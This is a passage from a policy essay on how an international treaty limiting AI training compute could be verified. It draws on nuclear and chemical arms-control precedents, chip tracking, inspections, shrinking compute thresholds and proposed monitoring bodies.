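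Customs records and bank transfers can help find missing chips without the host's consent, but they are less useful against a country that makes its own. Epoch estimated that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger accounts for only about 11 per cent of them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "know your customer" rule, or something similar, to learn how China uses computing power. Even a perfect count of chips would show what a country could train but leave its actual training runs unknown.

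Nuclear inspectors have learned the danger of relying on declared inventories. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that their original system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while that system was in place.

### Records that chips could keep

The most informative evidence would come from the chips. A chip or data centre could keep a signed record of its work, much as a CTBTO station signs its recordings. Cryptography might let inspectors confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without seeing how the run worked. Other proposed mechanisms would report a chip's location or notify inspectors of a forbidden use.

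This is the least mature option. Baker wrote in 2023 that it seemed technically feasible but needed more research, and Wasil, Reed and their co-authors noted a year later that nobody had established how well some of these mechanisms would work in practice. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, writes in the essay *Proving the Negative* (2026) that by August 2026 researchers had shown how to limit disclosure in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but not in a whole system under attack by a hostile government.

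But if someone has tampered with the chip, even a correctly signed record may be false from the start. If states can't trust the monitoring, Barnett's last resort is to switch off the chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. That would be convincing but very expensive, since the chips could do no useful work.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for monitoring AI development than it was for monitoring nuclear tests. The CTBTO can send its recordings to every signatory because seismic recordings reveal few industrial secrets. Daley points out that even brief summaries of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. Rivals could also store the summaries and analyse them years later with better AI.

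### Inspectors at the door

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, check them for tampering and compare their records with the owner's declaration. They could also visit chip factories and interview an AI company's staff. Factory inspections have a precedent in arms control. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that for thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

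Baker roughly estimated that if the rules covered only large-scale AI development in data centres, the direct cost of inspections would be similar to, or lower than, what states already accept for nuclear inspections. He thought secrecy concerns would also be manageable if the methods protected private data, since the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

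States can withdraw their consent to monitoring, though. Wasil and colleagues record in their case studies that Russia halted inspections under New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Military data centres would be hard to monitor from the start because, as Barnett notes, even a state with nothing to hide in them would have to prove that to its rivals.

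### A threshold that decays

Suppose that inspectors could measure training compute perfectly. They would still have a problem that the CTBTO has never had, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

where *C*₀ is the compute needed at the start. In February 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10 for *g*, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value lay between 2 and 50. A model that needs 100 units of compute today would then need 10 after one year, 1 after two and 0.1 after three.

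A treaty might ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations because models trained with more than that seem dangerous. An H100 working at a third of its top speed performs about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so a run at the limit takes about 17,500 of them. The table shows how the number of chips needed to reach the same capability in 100 days would fall as training methods improved.

| Yearly gain | At signature | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
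|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Ho's range) | 17,500 | 8,800 | 4,400 | 2,200 |
| 2.7 times | 17,500 | 6,500 | 2,400 | 900 |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 17,500 | 1,750 | 175 | 18 |
| 50 times (high end) | 17,500 | 350 | 7 | Less than 1 |

The second row uses a 2024 estimate that the compute required halves every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still includes this estimate in its calculations. Other estimates vary widely. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at 1.6 times a year if training data and model size stay the same, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites 6 times, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests it might be 60 times.

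Limits on nuclear yield do not become outdated in this way. The 150-kiloton limit agreed in 1974 still referred to the same size of explosion when it took effect sixteen years later, and the CTBTO's threshold of about 500 tonnes will do so in 2040. A compute limit that waited sixteen years for ratification would be useless at almost any rate in the table.

The fastest rates may be too high. If efficiency had risen tenfold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, released nearly six years earlier, which Ho finds hard to believe. Much of the gain also seems to depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations that help large training runs more than small ones. In one comparison,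 a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a tiny run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger.

If that pattern holds, a cheat with a few hundred chips would benefit less than the table indicates, and a treaty that capped the largest runs might itself slow the decay. But the evidence comes from runs far smaller than today's, and Ho notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute. A cheat could also train a small model on a large model's answers, which can save most of the compute.

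A treaty could lower its limit on a fixed schedule, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. Barnett also proposes restricting research that makes training more efficient, with regular interviews of the relatively few people able to do it. That would be far more intrusive than anything in the chemical or nuclear treaties, and it would work poorly once AI systems did the research.

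A limit on training would also miss capability gained by running a finished model for longer. A model that took 10,000 chips or more to train may run on a handful, and its files can fit on an ordinary hard drive, so nobody could prove that every copy had been deleted. Barnett considers this the main reason to prevent the training of dangerous models instead of trying to contain them afterwards.

### What kind of body could do the monitoring?

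Baker is the most hopeful of the writers on this subject. He looked at the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty and found no known major failures. All three systems had grown out of weaker ones. He therefore advised governments to develop secure ways of checking chips and to set up a limited monitoring system early, with powers they could quickly extend. The record includes only a few known attempts at serious cheating, so it is less reassuring than it sounds, but his advice to start small doesn't depend on it.

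Akash Wasil, who led the work on the ten verification methods, doubts that detection would be enough. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024), published on the legal site Lawfare, examines how the IAEA and the OPCW dealt with violations. Iranian dissidents exposed their country's secret nuclear programme and IAEA inspectors then confirmed the violation, but the United States badly weakened the resulting agreement by withdrawing in 2018. After the OPCW found Syria in violation, Russia shielded it in the UN Security Council. Wasil concluded that an AI agreement should aim to gain time for safety research, since no agreement is likely to last for ever.

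Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a treaty organization with a monitoring network like the CTBTO's. The organization would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and follow up anomalies with inspections. An anomaly could trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to make an accusation. This would avoid the political reluctance that has left the OPCW's challenge inspection unused, but it would require very reliable measurements. With automatic inspections, the mistake about Microsoft's cooling equipment might have sent inspectors to Wisconsin unnecessarily.

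Daley proposes a narrower arrangement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, and a jointly governed technical secretariat would check the declarations against chip records and inventories. The secretariat could ask for access if it found discrepancies. Both countries could keep developing AI as long as they gave each other this warning. Daley concedes that a country confident of a decisive lead would have little reason to join.

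Better technology might not make agreement easier. States afraid of spying will restrict what inspectors can see, which leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents of a treaty can use that doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not have calculated the right number, because it depended on how much uncertainty each government would accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

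Unlike the CTBTO's secretariat, Daley's could not give everyone the raw data, so outsiders could not check its conclusions. Daley suggests letting the inspected country audit what the secretariat collected and kept. The audit might reassure that country, but everyone else would have to trust the secretariat, as they trust the OPCW's laboratories.

### Could scientists start before there is a treaty?

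Daley takes the Geneva seismologists as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement. He calls them an imperfect model because they had two decades to do their work and an arms control system already in place. An AI group would need short rounds of testing, which could begin as unofficial or separate national exercises. Chip makers, cloud companies, AI laboratories and independent scientists would test what each monitoring method detects, what secrets it exposes and how quickly it gives warning.

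Such a group could practise on ordinary data centres, as the seismologists did on earthquakes, and begin with a task that threatens nobody. Teams from several countries could estimate the capacity of the same commercial data centres from satellite images, and the owners could then reveal the true figures. This would be a proficiency test for remote measurement, and a much better check than Epoch has had, since it has known the true cooling capacity of only two sites. In a harder round, an operator could run a large training job at one of several sites and ask the teams to identify which one.

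They also had a mandate from governments, which an AI group still lacks. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Monitoring methods are an obvious example of such tools, and many of the people an AI group would need are colleagues of the signatories. But the letter is addressed only to the US government, and a group with no other government's backing would have trouble convincing China.

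Britain's plan could reach more governments. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes China as well as the United States, unlike the government network that tests AI models together. Measuring computing power is not one of the four subjects, but a technical group could fit under independent checks if the members wanted one. Governments likewise gave the seismologists their mandate before agreeing on a test ban.
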